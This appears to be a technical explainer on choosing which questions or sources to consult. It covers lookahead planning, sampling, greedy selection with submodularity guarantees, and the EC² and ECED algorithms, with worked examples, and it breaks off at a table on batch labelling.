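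Looking further ahead can also make results worse. An early version of Sengupta's three-step search fell back on the one-step choice when it ran out of time, and on one task it scored 38 percentage points below two-step search. Running the two-step search first and using its choice as the fallback fixed this. Repeated planning can go wrong even without a time limit. In a constructed example with four free questions, an agent that always looked two steps ahead was right every time, while one that looked three steps ahead was right 97% of the time.

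Errors in the probabilities can matter more than the depth of the search. Sengupta had agents identify one of 111 items by asking a language model yes-or-no questions. Three-step lookahead found the item 48–50% of the time when the probabilities were estimated from answers by the same model family that was answering the questions. The success rate fell to 18–19% when a different family answered.

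### Sampling possible results

Sampling can estimate the value of a large set of sources without going through every pattern of results. The agent uses its model to draw a random set of results, finds the best act given those results and its expected payoff, and repeats. The average of these payoffs estimates the expected payoff of deciding with the whole set. Krause and Guestrin point out that the number of samples required can be bounded with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to stray from its expected value.

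At high stakes in the running example, the best act's expected payoff always lies between 0 and 100. About 740 samples are enough to estimate its average within 5 units with 95% confidence, however many sources the set contains. Estimating it within 1 unit takes about 18,400 samples, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which rule out a guaranteed bound on proportional error. If only one pattern in a million would change the decision, a few thousand samples will probably miss it and give an estimate of zero. That error is harmless unless detecting the pattern would prevent an enormous loss. Sampling also estimates the value of only one set at a time, so the agent still needs a way to decide which sets to evaluate.

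### Learning a policy in advance

An agent that faces the same kind of decision thousands of times can do most of the calculation during training. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, trained a neural network to choose each measurement by its effect on the whole sequence that follows. Their training data contain every measurement for every case, so the network can learn from sequences that nobody followed. They compared the network with seven other methods on 12 datasets, four of them artificial and built to reward planning. Each score below is an average of predictive performance over different levels of spending.

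| Datasets and budget | Full-sequence method | Best one-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, agent decides when to stop | 0.894 | 0.664 |
| Real, agent decides when to stop | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| Artificial, fixed budget | 0.667 | 0.480 |
| Real, fixed budget | 0.689 | 0.686 |

Training took between seven minutes and about three and a half hours, but the trained network processed each entire test set in under two seconds. On a diabetes dataset, the network learned to check a patient's age first and to order a triglyceride test only for some patients. A one-step method usually ordered the triglyceride test immediately, but scored slightly higher overall on that dataset. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani expect one-step selection to do well when measurements contribute separately, cost about the same, and rarely determine which measurement should come next.

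Planning for later measurements can also make the early ones less useful. In *BRiG-AFA* (2026), Feng, Li and Li train a model to predict the risk that will remain after future measurements. On a physics dataset, the model was less accurate than its one-step counterpart with budgets of two or four measurements, and more accurate with eight or 16. If an agent may have to act early, training it for that deadline is therefore safer.

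Language models can learn such policies too. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained one to reason about what to ask, using rewards based on expected information gain. In Twenty Questions, it did better than methods that estimate information gain before each question, with much less computation. The training also helped on a test of clinical dialogue. The researchers found that adding a reward for information from later questions can improve the model's choices in tasks where a question that yields little at first makes later ones more informative.

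### Choosing a calculation

A better calculation is worth doing only if it might change which query the agent makes, or whether the agent makes one at all. In the table, stakes are low when a mistake in choosing queries would be a smaller loss than the extra computation.

| Number of sources | How they depend on one another | Stakes | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Mostly separate contributions | Low | One-step estimate | Misses answers that pay only together |
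| Up to about ten | Any structure the agent can model | Moderate or high | Exact, working backwards | Errors in the model |
| Up to hundreds | A single chain, observed exactly | Moderate or high | Krause and Guestrin's chain method | Noise, or links to a second chain |
| Dozens | Independent given one of two states | High, with single answers too weak to change the decision | Heckerman and colleagues' ranked sets | Shared errors, and complements far apart in the ranking |
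| Several options, each measurable many times | Weak links between options | Moderate or high | Tolpin and Shimony's blinkered rule | Strong links between options |
| Dozens | Some answers show where to look next | High | Two- or three-step lookahead, or rollout | Search cost, or a poor description of the hidden cause |
| Many, in one fixed set | Any structure that allows quick updating | High, but not dependent on very rare results | Sampling | Doesn't choose the set |
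| Many | Complex, with plenty of complete past cases | Low for each decision, high over thousands | Learned policy | New cases that differ from the training data |

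## When picking the best next source is good enough

There are 142,506 ways to choose five sources out of 30. Greedy selection avoids comparing them all. It takes the source with the highest marginal value, recalculates the marginal values of the others, and repeats until it has five, which requires only 140 calculations. For some problems, the result is provably close in value to the best possible set, but for others it can miss almost all of the value. In what follows, the agent chooses the whole set before it sees any answers.

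### Diminishing returns

Suppose an agent can ask a user two of three questions. Question A reveals facts 1 to 4, B reveals facts 1 to 3, and C reveals facts 5 and 6. Every fact is worth the same. A and B have the highest standalone values, but together they reveal only four facts. A greedy agent starts with A. It then finds that B would add nothing and C would add two facts, so it picks C and learns all six.

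The number of facts revealed is a submodular function of the set of questions. A function f is submodular if, whenever a set S is part of a larger set T and x is a source outside T,

f(S and x) − f(S) ≥ f(T and x) − f(T)

In the example, the more questions the agent has asked, the fewer new facts another question can reveal. When f is the value of information in a particular decision, this is the condition for weak substitutes.

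Greedy selection can still fall short of the best set. Suppose an agent can ask two questions, where question D reveals facts 1 to 4, E reveals facts 5 to 8, and F reveals facts 3 to 6. Each reveals four facts, so the agent could start with any of them. If it starts with F, either remaining question adds only two facts, for a total of six, while D and E together would have revealed eight.

### Why greedy selection gets at least 63%

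Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved a limit on how much value greedy selection can lose. Suppose f, the value of a set of sources, is submodular, starts at zero, and never falls when the agent adds a source. If the agent picks L sources of equal cost, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of the best possible value. This guarantee is 75% for two sources, 67% for five and 65% for ten, and it never drops below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

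The proof tracks the gap between the greedy set and the best set of L sources, whose value we can call V*. After t picks, the greedy set has value F_t. Adding the whole best set to it would bring the value to at least V*, so those L sources would together add at least V* − F_t. With diminishing returns, their separate marginal values must sum to at least as much, so one of them must add at least (V* − F_t)/L. The greedy agent picks something at least that good. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/L of the remaining gap:

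V* − F_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/L)(V* − F_t)

After L picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of V*, which is less than 37%. If the agent makes 2L picks, it gets at least 86% of the value of the best set of L sources, by the same inequality.

The agent can also use this argument to check its result. The best set of L sources can't be worth more than the value of the greedy set plus the L largest marginal values among the remaining sources. After A and C, question B adds nothing, so no pair can reveal more than six facts. After F and D, question E would still add two, so the best pair might reveal up to eight.

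More computation can improve the guarantee. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) try every starting set of a given size and complete each one greedily. For five picks, trying every first source raises the guarantee from 67% to 75%, and trying every first pair raises it to 82%. Each source added to the starting set multiplies the computation by roughly the number of sources available. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee more with the same order of computation.

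### When sources have different costs

Suppose the agent has a budget of 10. If it ignores costs, it may spend the whole budget on one source worth 5 when it could have bought ten sources worth 4 each. Ranking by marginal value per unit of cost fixes this, but can fail in another way. If one source costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 10 and is worth 10, the agent buys the first and can no longer afford the second.

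A simple remedy is to take the better of the per-cost greedy set and the best single source within the budget, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) does when choosing tests for AI models. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible value, which is half of 63%. The greedy set and the first source that doesn't fit in the remaining budget would together reach 63%, so one of them must be worth at least half of that.

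*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* describes a slower method that restores the full 63%. The agent starts from every set of three sources within budget and extends each by repeatedly adding the source with the highest marginal value per unit of cost. It also checks the smaller sets, then keeps the best result overall. The work grows with the fifth power of the number of sources instead of the square. For 100 sources, that is on the order of ten billion calculations instead of ten thousand.

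These guarantees assume a fixed budget. An agent that pays a fee for each query tries to maximise value minus fees, and adding a source can lower that total. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* notes that greedy selection has no constant-factor guarantee in general for functions that can fall in this way. Suppose each of 100 facts is worth 1. One source reveals them all for a fee of 98, and 100 other sources each reveal a different fact for a fee of 0.10. The large source has the highest net gain, 2 compared with 0.90 for each small source, so a greedy agent buys it and has nothing left to learn. Its net gain is 2, when buying all the small sources instead would have given it 90.

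With submodularity, this agent at least knows when to stop buying. If no single remaining source is worth its fee, no group of them is worth its combined fees, because the group can't add more than the sum of its members' marginal values. Heckerman and colleagues warned about pairs of sources that are worth buying only together, but such pairs can't exist in a submodular problem.

### When information gain qualifies

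*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2005) shows that information gain is submodular if the sources are independent given the hidden variables the agent wants to learn about. Thermometers, for example, meet this condition if each one measures the true temperatures with its own random error.

To see why, write H for entropy, U for the hidden variables and S for the sources chosen so far. A new source x adds

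H(x given S) − H(x given U)

The first term is how unpredictable the new answer is, given the earlier ones. It never increases as S grows, because on average extra information never makes an answer harder to predict. The second term is how unpredictable the answer would be to someone who knew the truth, which is noise. This term doesn't depend on S, because the sources are independent given U. The gain from x therefore never rises as the agent adds sources.

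In the running example, one answer that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits, and a second such answer with independent errors adds 0.21 bits.

The condition can fail even for simple sources. Suppose two fair coins land independently, and the agent wants to know whether they differ (their "exclusive or"). Seeing one coin gives 0 bits of information about this, but seeing both gives 1 bit. The coins are independent, but once we know whether they differ, either one determines the other.

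If the agent wanted to know how both coins landed, each coin would give exactly 1 bit and greedy selection would be safe. An agent can often satisfy the condition by adding to the hidden variables it tries to learn about. For example, two sources that share a bias may be independent given both the right answer and the bias, though not given the answer alone. But the agent then counts information about the bias as valuable, even if it doesn't help with the answer.

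A cruder method than choosing sources for information gain is to pick those whose answers are jointly most uncertain. Joint uncertainty is always submodular for sources with a finite number of possible answers, but it also counts uncertainty that comes from noise, so this method favors unpredictable sources whether or not they are informative. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* compares the two methods on temperature sensors in a research laboratory. Five sensors chosen for information gain predicted regional temperatures more accurately than any set of up to 20 chosen by joint uncertainty. On data from 77 traffic detectors, the sets chosen by joint uncertainty had slightly less information gain than random sets.

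If an agent's estimate of every marginal gain is within ε of the truth, the guarantee for L picks falls by at most 2Lε, so errors of up to 0.01 bits over ten picks lower it by at most 0.2 bits. A weighted sum of submodular functions with nonnegative weights is also submodular. So if information gain is submodular in each task, an agent that serves many tasks can choose one set of sources for its average task.

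Even for sources that meet the independence condition, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. The proof uses problems like the one with questions A, B and C. If each fact is an independent fair coin toss, revealing it gives 1 bit, so maximising information gain means covering as many facts as possible. Computer scientists already knew that this covering problem has the same limit.

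### Why decision value does not

The value of a decision can behave differently, even when the sources are independent given a single hidden state. Krause and Guestrin prove this with two observations that are each right three-quarters of the time. A right choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and doing nothing scores 0. One observation leaves the decision-maker indifferent between acting and doing nothing, so it is worth 0. Both together are worth (3/4)² − 3 × (1/4)² = 0.375. They explain that a decision-maker may need several observations before changing an action.

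The table uses the running example at high stakes, with slightly better sources. It shows what each further answer adds when every answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent.

| Answer | Information gain added (bits) | Value added at low stakes | Value added at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.119 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | 0.100 | 0 | 22 |
| Third | 0.086 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 0.075 | 0 | 13.9 |

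Information gain falls steadily with each added answer, as the 2005 result implies. Decision value isn't submodular at either level of stakes. At low stakes, any two of these answers are substitutes, but the third adds more than the second because it can break a tie. Testing sources in pairs is therefore not enough to show that greedy selection is safe.

Greedy selection can lose most of the available value. Suppose that at high stakes the agent may ask two questions. It can ask two of these colleagues about the main decision, or ask about two minor matters where each answer is worth 1. A greedy agent asks about the minor matters and gets 2 instead of 22. It would still choose them if each answer were worth only 0.01.

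The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how close a value function is to being submodular. It is the smallest ratio, over all sets, of the sum of the sources' separate marginal values to the value they add together, capped at 1. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when it is 0.5. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* uses this bound for a measure that isn't submodular, and finds that greedy selection does much better in practice. But for the 70% answers, γ is 0 at both stakes, so the bound guarantees nothing. At high stakes, two answers add nothing separately and 22 together. At low stakes, an agent with one answer gains nothing from either of two more, but 8.4 from both.

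Some researchers replace the objective with a similar one that is submodular. In *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) choose sensors to limit the worst penalty for a wrong classification. Suppose the object is a drone, and the penalty is 0.6 for mistaking it for a bird and 0.4 for mistaking it for a balloon. One sensor can rule out a bird and another can rule out a balloon. Used alone, the balloon sensor leaves the worst penalty at 0.6, but after the bird sensor it cuts the worst penalty from 0.4 to 0. The total penalty falls by 0.6 with the bird sensor and 0.4 with the balloon sensor, in either order. Bhargav and colleagues propose a measure based on this total, which is submodular and has a better guarantee.

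*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) similarly replaces its original measure with one that has a guarantee when tracing a model's outputs to its training data. It recommends the original measure when staying faithful to the question matters more than the guarantee. The same caution applies to an agent that uses information gain in place of decision value, because the 63% guarantee then applies to the information gained rather than the decision value.

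### Choosing among separate options

Decision value can have diminishing returns in one common kind of problem, where a decision-maker must pick one item, such as a case of wine, and can first pay to test a batch of them. *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem* (Shperberg and Shimony, 2017) proves that the value of the tests is submodular if each test reveals an item's exact quality, the items' qualities are independent, and the quality of the item that currently looks best is already known.

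Suppose you could buy a wine whose quality is known to be 8. Wine 1 is equally likely to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and wine 2 is equally likely to be 4 or 10. Testing wine 1 gives a one-in-five chance of improving on the 8 by 1, so it is worth 0.2. Testing wine 2 gives an even chance of improving on it by 2, so it is worth 1. Both tests together are worth 1.1, because finding that wine 1 is a 9 helps only if wine 2 is a 4.

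The proof follows the same reasoning. An untested wine never becomes the best choice, since its expected quality is no higher than 8 and testing other wines doesn't change that expectation. A tested wine is useful only if it is better than the known wine and every other tested wine. Each additional test can only raise the quality that the others have to beat.

The result also covers imperfect tests if the decision-maker can test each item only once. The running example doesn't contradict the result, because the colleagues in it all give noisy answers to the same question.

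The result can also fail when the items are correlated. In one of Shperberg and Shimony's examples, the known item is worth 10. Two others are each worth either 5 or 13, a third is worth either 0 or 18, and the number of high values among these three is always even. Testing one of the two items worth 5 or 13 is worth 1.5, but testing both is worth 4.75 because together they reveal the third item's value. Shperberg and Shimony cite a 2016 result by Javad Azimi, Xiaoli Fern and Alan Fern that allows correlated items when the decision-maker may choose only an item with a known value. An employer that never hires anyone without an interview is in this position, if interviews reveal exactly how good the candidates are.

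The value of the current favourite may also be uncertain. Suppose the favourite is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12, and its rival is equally likely to be worth 5 or 9. Testing either one alone cannot change the choice, so greedy selection would test neither. Testing both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time the favourite is worth 8 and the rival 9.

Shperberg and Shimony suggest running greedy selection twice, once with the favourite's test already in the batch and once without it, and taking the better result. They prove that the value of a batch is also submodular in the first run if the items are independent and the favourite can never turn out worse than another item's expected value. Both conditions hold here. The rival's test adds 0.25 once the favourite's is in the batch, so the first run would find the useful pair if the tests were cheap enough.

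Shperberg and Shimony tried this on quality data for white wines, with between one and 20 alternatives to the favourite and a random fee for each test. Ordinary greedy selection achieved 99% of the best possible value after fees, and the double run achieved 99.3%. With some results stored for reuse, the second run added only a few percent to the computing time. They say that theory guarantees near-optimal results here, but the 63% guarantee doesn't extend to value after fees, so the tests are better evidence than the theory that greedy selection works well for wines like these.

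### What is possible in general

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner show that the difficulty of choosing sources depends on whether they are substitutes. If the sources are weak substitutes for the decision at hand, efficient algorithms can find a set with almost 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, provided the agent can accurately estimate the value of any set. This holds when the agent has a budget or can use only a limited number of sources. It also holds under some more complex rules, such as at most two questions per person, though these may require a more elaborate algorithm than plain greedy selection.

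When sources are not substitutes, picking the best next one carries no comparable guarantee. Chen and Waggoner prove that sets of sources can have any pattern of values in which adding a source never lowers the value. In their construction, each source reveals one independent fair coin toss, and the payoffs can be chosen to give each set of tosses any value that meets this condition.

Suppose the agent can choose ten of 40 sources, and every set of up to ten is worthless except one secret set of ten. Larger sets have some value, but it depends only on their size. Checking any set other than the secret one therefore gives no clue about which set is the secret one, and there are about 848 million sets of ten. Chen and Waggoner use this kind of problem to prove that no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value unless it calculates the value of exponentially many sets. This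 holds even if the agent knows that the sources are complements.

The relationships between real sources are seldom so hard to detect. An agent that finds a coded message and a key can guess that they belong together, treat the pair as a single source with a combined cost, and compare it with the other sources during greedy selection.

### A checklist for greedy selection

An agent can go through these questions before relying on greedy selection:

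1. Does each source reveal definite facts, each with a fixed value of its own? If so, greedy selection is safe.
2. Is the goal information gain? Greedy selection is safe if the sources are independent given everything the agent wants to learn. Shared errors usually break this condition.
3. Is the agent picking one of several options? Greedy selection is safe if their values are independent, the agent can test each option only once, and nothing more can be learned about the current favourite.
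4. Is it some other decision? The agent should calculate marginal values for some pairs and triples. If a source ever becomes more valuable after another, the guarantee fails. Finding no such case is encouraging but doesn't prove that the problem is safe.
5. Do single answers leave the decision unchanged? The agent should then evaluate groups of answers, or use one of the methods that look further ahead.
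6. Do costs differ? With a fixed budget, the agent should rank sources by marginal value per unit of cost and compare the result with the best single source. If it pays fees instead, it has no guaranteed fraction of the best net value.

### What 63% does not say about a price

The guarantee applies to the total value of a set, so an agent can't use it to estimate the value of a single query. Suppose each fact in the first example is worth 10 and the agent can ask two questions. Greedy selection assigns question A a value of 40 because it picks A first. But if A were unavailable, the agent would ask B and C and still learn five of the six facts, so having A available is worth only 10.

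In a larger problem, the agent may not know the best total with or without a given source. Suppose greedy selection finds a set worth 80 that leaves the source out. The best set without the source could be worth anything from 80 to about 127, and so could the best set with it. The source might therefore be worth anything from nothing to almost 47. The 63% guarantee alone can't narrow this range, but the check based on the remaining marginal values can.

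Fees make the problem worse. If the best set is worth 100 and costs 60, the profit is 40. A greedy set with the same cost might be worth only 63, for a profit of 3. If both sets cost 70, the best set still makes a profit of 30, but the greedy set could lose 7.

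## Choosing questions as answers come in

An agent that sees each answer before it chooses the next question can often ask far fewer questions. Suppose software has ranked 1,023 documents by sensitivity, and every document above some cutoff needs redaction. The agent doesn't know the cutoff, but it can pay a lawyer to check individual documents. There are 1,024 possible cutoffs, so an agent that starts with the middle document and keeps halving the range finds the right one after ten checks. It then knows whether each of the other 1,013 documents needs redaction. If the agent checked documents in random order, it would need about 680 checks on average to be certain of the cutoff. If it had to choose the whole set in advance, it would need to check all 1,023, because neighbouring cutoffs differ on only one document.

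In active learning, a learner chooses which examples people should label. These examples are not a random sample, so the usual statistical guarantees about the learner's accuracy on new cases may fail. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes a remedy. The learner first draws a random pool of examples, then asks for labels until the labels it has imply the rest. The whole pool is then a labelled random sample, so the guarantees apply again.

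### Diminishing returns after every answer

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection covers sets that the agent chooses in advance. Golovin and Krause extend it to plans that react to answers. Let Δ(x | ψ) be the expected gain from asking question x when the agent already has the answers ψ. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. No run of answers, however surprising, may make another question more valuable. Ordinary submodularity is less demanding, because it only restricts the average over possible answers.

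Information gain fails this stricter test. In the running example, suppose one source that is right 90% of the time has answered "A". A second source with the same accuracy and independent errors has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. If it answers "B", the agent is back at even odds, and the expected gain from a third such source rises to 0.53 bits.

The problem of placing sensors that may break passes this test. If sensors fail independently, a failure leaves a gap in coverage but never makes another location more useful than it was at the start.

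If the objective is adaptive submodular and no question has a negative expected gain, an agent that always asks the question with the highest expected gain gets at least 63% of the value of the best plan with the same number of questions. This guarantee weakens gradually as the agent's probabilities become less accurate, falling to 49% if each is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true probability.

The property also saves computation. A question's old score is never lower than its current value, so the agent starts by rescoring the question at the top of its list. If the new score is still higher than every other question's old score, the agent asks that question without rescoring the rest. On two sensor-selection problems, this shortcut made the calculation roughly 4 to 40 times faster.

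### Binary search with reliable answers

Generalized binary search applies the halving idea to any list of hypotheses in which each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question. After each answer, the agent drops the hypotheses that conflict with it, then asks the question that eliminates the most probability on average per unit of cost. For yes-or-no questions with equal costs, this question splits the remaining probability most evenly and has the highest information gain.

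The method isn't always optimal, because an even split now can leave hypotheses that are hard to separate later. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists what researchers have proved about this method and similar ones. With n equally likely hypotheses and yes-or-no questions, the method's average cost is at most ln n times the minimum, or about 6.9 times for 1,000 hypotheses.

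When some hypotheses are rarer than others, Sanjoy Dasgupta's 2004 bound for equal costs is 4 ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the probability of the rarest one. If one of ten hypotheses has a one-in-a-million probability, the bound is about 55 times the minimum. Zhuo and Nagarajan remove the dependence on rare hypotheses by having their agent instead ask the question that eliminates the largest expected number of hypotheses per unit of cost, counting all hypotheses equally, however unlikely. The bound for n hypotheses becomes 8(1 + ln n), or about 26 for ten.

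*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) shows where the logarithm comes from. Any plan that identifies the truth must first cut the list of hypotheses in half, so the cheapest set of questions that guarantees a halving costs no more than the best plan does in its worst case. An agent that repeatedly asks such a set will reduce 1,000 hypotheses to one in about ten rounds, at no more than about ten times the best plan's worst-case cost. Finding the cheapest set is hard, so the method uses an approximate one, which raises the factor to about 36. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can in general avoid a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

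Greedy questioning can do much better than these bounds suggest. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) tested it on five versions of a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms, each with the unknown symptoms filled in at random. The greedy method identified a toxin after fewer than nine questions on average, within 0.1% of a lower limit for any plan. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, it came within 4% of the limit.

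### When the agent only needs a decision

Binary search is meant to identify the true hypothesis, but an agent may need to know only which action is best. Suppose an outage has 100 equally likely causes. A restart fixes 99 of them, and undoing an update fixes the last. Each check confirms or rules out one cause, so checking the last cause is enough to choose the right fix.

Generalized binary search does not favor that check, because every check splits the probability in the same way. If it leaves the last cause until the end, it needs about 50 checks on average. In random order, it needs about 34. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, use this kind of problem to show that binary search can need about n/2 times the minimum number of checks.

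One fix is to measure information about the decision instead of the cause. This picks the right check immediately in the outage, but it fails on another problem that Golovin and colleagues construct. Suppose the agent must find which of 1,024 accounts a payment belongs to. It can look up ten yes-or-no answers in a record, one for each binary digit of the account's number, but there is an even chance that a privacy setting has reversed all ten. A log shows whether the setting was on. The agent can also check accounts one at a time.

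An agent can identify the account in 11 questions by using the log and the record's ten answers. But neither the log nor any single answer from the record gives any information about the account on its own. Only the individual account checks have a positive score, so an agent that chooses questions by one-step information gain or one-step value of information checks the accounts one at a time and needs about 512 checks on average. In problems of this form with n hypotheses, both rules need on the order of n/log n times the minimum number of questions.

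### How EC² works

Golovin and colleagues propose an algorithm called EC², short for equivalence class edge cutting. It scores questions by how well they separate hypotheses that call for different decisions:

1. Group the hypotheses by the decision that each one calls for.
2. Link every pair of hypotheses in different groups. The weight of a link is the product of the two probabilities.
3. For each possible answer to a question, find the hypotheses it would eliminate. The answer cuts every link that has an eliminated hypothesis at either end.
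4. Average the weight cut over the possible answers, divide by the question's cost, and ask the question with the highest result.
5. Repeat until no links remain. All the surviving hypotheses then call for the same decision.

Suppose a customer's parcel is missing and there are four explanations.

| Explanation | Probability | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The courier lost it | 0.4 | Send another |
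| Someone stole it after delivery | 0.3 | Send another |
| The street name was wrong | 0.2 | Correct the address |
| The flat number was wrong | 0.1 | Correct the address |

The two groups have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the links between them have a total weight of 0.21. The agent can ask the courier whether it lost the parcel, or ask the customer whether the address was right.

If the courier says yes, only the first explanation survives, which cuts all 0.21. If the courier says no, that cuts the two links from the first explanation, which have a total weight of 0.12. The average weight cut is 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.156. The customer's answer cuts all 0.21 either way, so EC² selects the customer's question and finishes after one question. Generalized binary search would start with the courier's, because 40/60 is a more even split than 70/30, and would need 1.6 questions on average.

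EC² can still choose the wrong question, because it looks only one question ahead. If asking the courier costs 1 and asking the customer costs 1.5, their scores are 0.156 and 0.14, so EC² starts with the courier. The average cost is then 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.9, whereas asking the customer first would cost 1.5.

EC² needs only 11 questions in the account problem. Checking the log eliminates half of the 2,048 combinations of account and setting, which cuts about three-quarters of the link weight, while checking one account usually cuts very little. The EC² score therefore reflects progress that information gain doesn't measure.

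### The guarantee and its repair

The link weight that EC² cuts is adaptive submodular. From this, Golovin and colleagues concluded that its expected cost is at most

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the minimum, where p_min is again the probability of the rarest hypothesis. That is 5.6 for the parcel and about 16 for the account.

Their proof relied on a general theorem about the cost of reaching a goal by choosing questions greedily. In 2017, Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama found a flaw in the theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker one, with the bound squared, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample to that version.

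Their counterexample involves overlapping sources. Suppose an agent needs one confirmation, and each of four colleagues independently has a 0.28 probability of providing it. For a fee of 1, the agent can write to colleagues 1 and 2, to colleagues 3 and 4, or to colleagues 1 and 3. For 3.6, it can use an official source that always provides a confirmation.

The best plan is to write to the first two pairs in turn, then pay the official source if nobody confirms. It costs 2.50 on average. But all three pairs look equally good at the start, so a greedy agent may begin with colleagues 1 and 3. If neither confirms, it must write to both of the other pairs to reach colleagues 2 and 4. That plan costs 2.88, or 15% more, and a computer search found a similar problem where the greedy plan costs 30% more than the best one. Yet both the original theorem and its replacement imply that greedy questioning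 is optimal in these problems.

Al-Thani and colleagues had already proved a sound version of the general theorem in 2022, with a bound four times as large as the original. EC² meets the theorem's conditions, so its cost is at most 4(2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the minimum, or 22 times for the parcel and 65 times for the account. The smaller bound may still hold for EC², but the original argument doesn't prove it.

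### Noisy answers

EC² assumes that each hypothesis determines every answer. Golovin and colleagues extend it to unreliable answers by listing the possible mistakes as extra hypotheses. If exactly one of ten answers is wrong, for example, each hypothesis becomes ten copies, one for each answer that could be wrong. The copies belong to the same group, so the agent doesn't ask questions just to find out which answer was wrong. More generally, the agent can treat each complete pattern of answers as a hypothesis and group the patterns by the decision it would make after seeing every answer.

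The two colleagues in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. At high stakes, either answer alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth 22. Both say "A" 29% of the time, both say "B" 29% of the time, and they disagree the other 42%. The best choice is A in the first case, B in the second, and holding back in the third. The links between these cases have a total weight of 0.328, and one answer removes 0.267 of it. EC² therefore selects a first question that would be rejected under a one-step value estimate, because its answer alone is worth 0.

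However, EC² assumes that reaching the right decision is worth the fees. The agent always needs both answers here, so it should buy them only if they cost less than 11 each. If it followed EC², it would buy them at any price. An agent should therefore estimate the value of the whole plan before it uses EC² to choose the order of the questions.

EC² can also request a worthless answer when two acts are tied. At low stakes, A and B are equally good when the colleagues' answers conflict. If the agent's policy is to follow the first colleague in a conflict, that colleague's answer determines the choice. If the policy is to choose A in a conflict, a first answer of "B" leaves the choice undetermined, so EC² requests a second answer, even though both policies have the same expected payoff.

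The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of noisy sources grows. With ten of these colleagues, the least likely pattern of answers has a probability of 0.0004, so even the original bound is about 17. But the agent has only ten questions to ask, so if the fees are equal, no order of asking could cost more than ten times the minimum.

Listing every pattern also becomes impractical, so Golovin and colleagues devised a faster approximation, EffECXtive, which needs only the current probability of each hypothesis. They tested it by using it to find which of four economic theories best explains how a person chooses between lotteries. Each question offered two lotteries, and the simulated people sometimes chose the one that ranked lower under their theory. When the theories' parameters were fixed, EffECXtive identified the right theory more accurately than information gain, which in turn beat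 random questions. Binary search, one-step value of information and a rule that picks the question with the most unpredictable answer all did significantly worse than random. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

### When tests share a hidden cause

The errors in a doctor's tests may be independent once we know the patient's condition, but not if we know only the right treatment, because several conditions can call for the same treatment. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) adapts EC² to this situation. It also allows for persistent noise, where repeating a test gives the same wrong result.

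A noisy result rarely eliminates a condition, so the agent can't simply cut links. It could instead multiply each link's weight by the probabilities of the result under the two conditions it connects. Chen and colleagues show that this favors noisy tests. Suppose three conditions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two call for the same treatment. The links have a total weight of 0.24. A coin toss multiplies every link's weight by 0.5 × 0.5 whatever the result, which reduces the total by 0.18. A perfectly reliable test for the first condition reduces it by only 0.112 on average, so the agent would prefer the coin toss.

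The ECED algorithm divides the probability of the result under each condition by the probability of that condition's most likely result. A condition therefore keeps its full weight if the result is its most likely one, and loses weight otherwise. For the coin toss, both results are equally likely under every condition, so no condition loses weight and the score is 0. The reliable test keeps its score of 0.112.

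ECED also corrects for lopsided noise. Suppose a faulty device reads "positive" 90% of the time whatever the condition. A "negative" reading would shrink every link, because it is unusual under all three conditions. ECED therefore subtracts the reduction that even the least affected condition would produce, so the device scores 0.

For yes-or-no tests whose error rates don't depend on the condition, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how many tests ECED needs to reach a target error rate. The limit is the number of tests in the best plan multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on powers of logarithms. This guarantee is weaker than the one for EC² because the best plan in the comparison has to reach a lower error rate than the target.

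### Buying labels in batches

An agent often has to request many labels at once, because retraining a large model after every label is slow and people find it easier to label many examples in one sitting. But the agent can't react to answers within a batch, so it needs more labels in total. In the document example, a well-chosen batch of three splits the range into quarters.

| Labels per batch | Batches needed | Total labels |
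|---|---|---|
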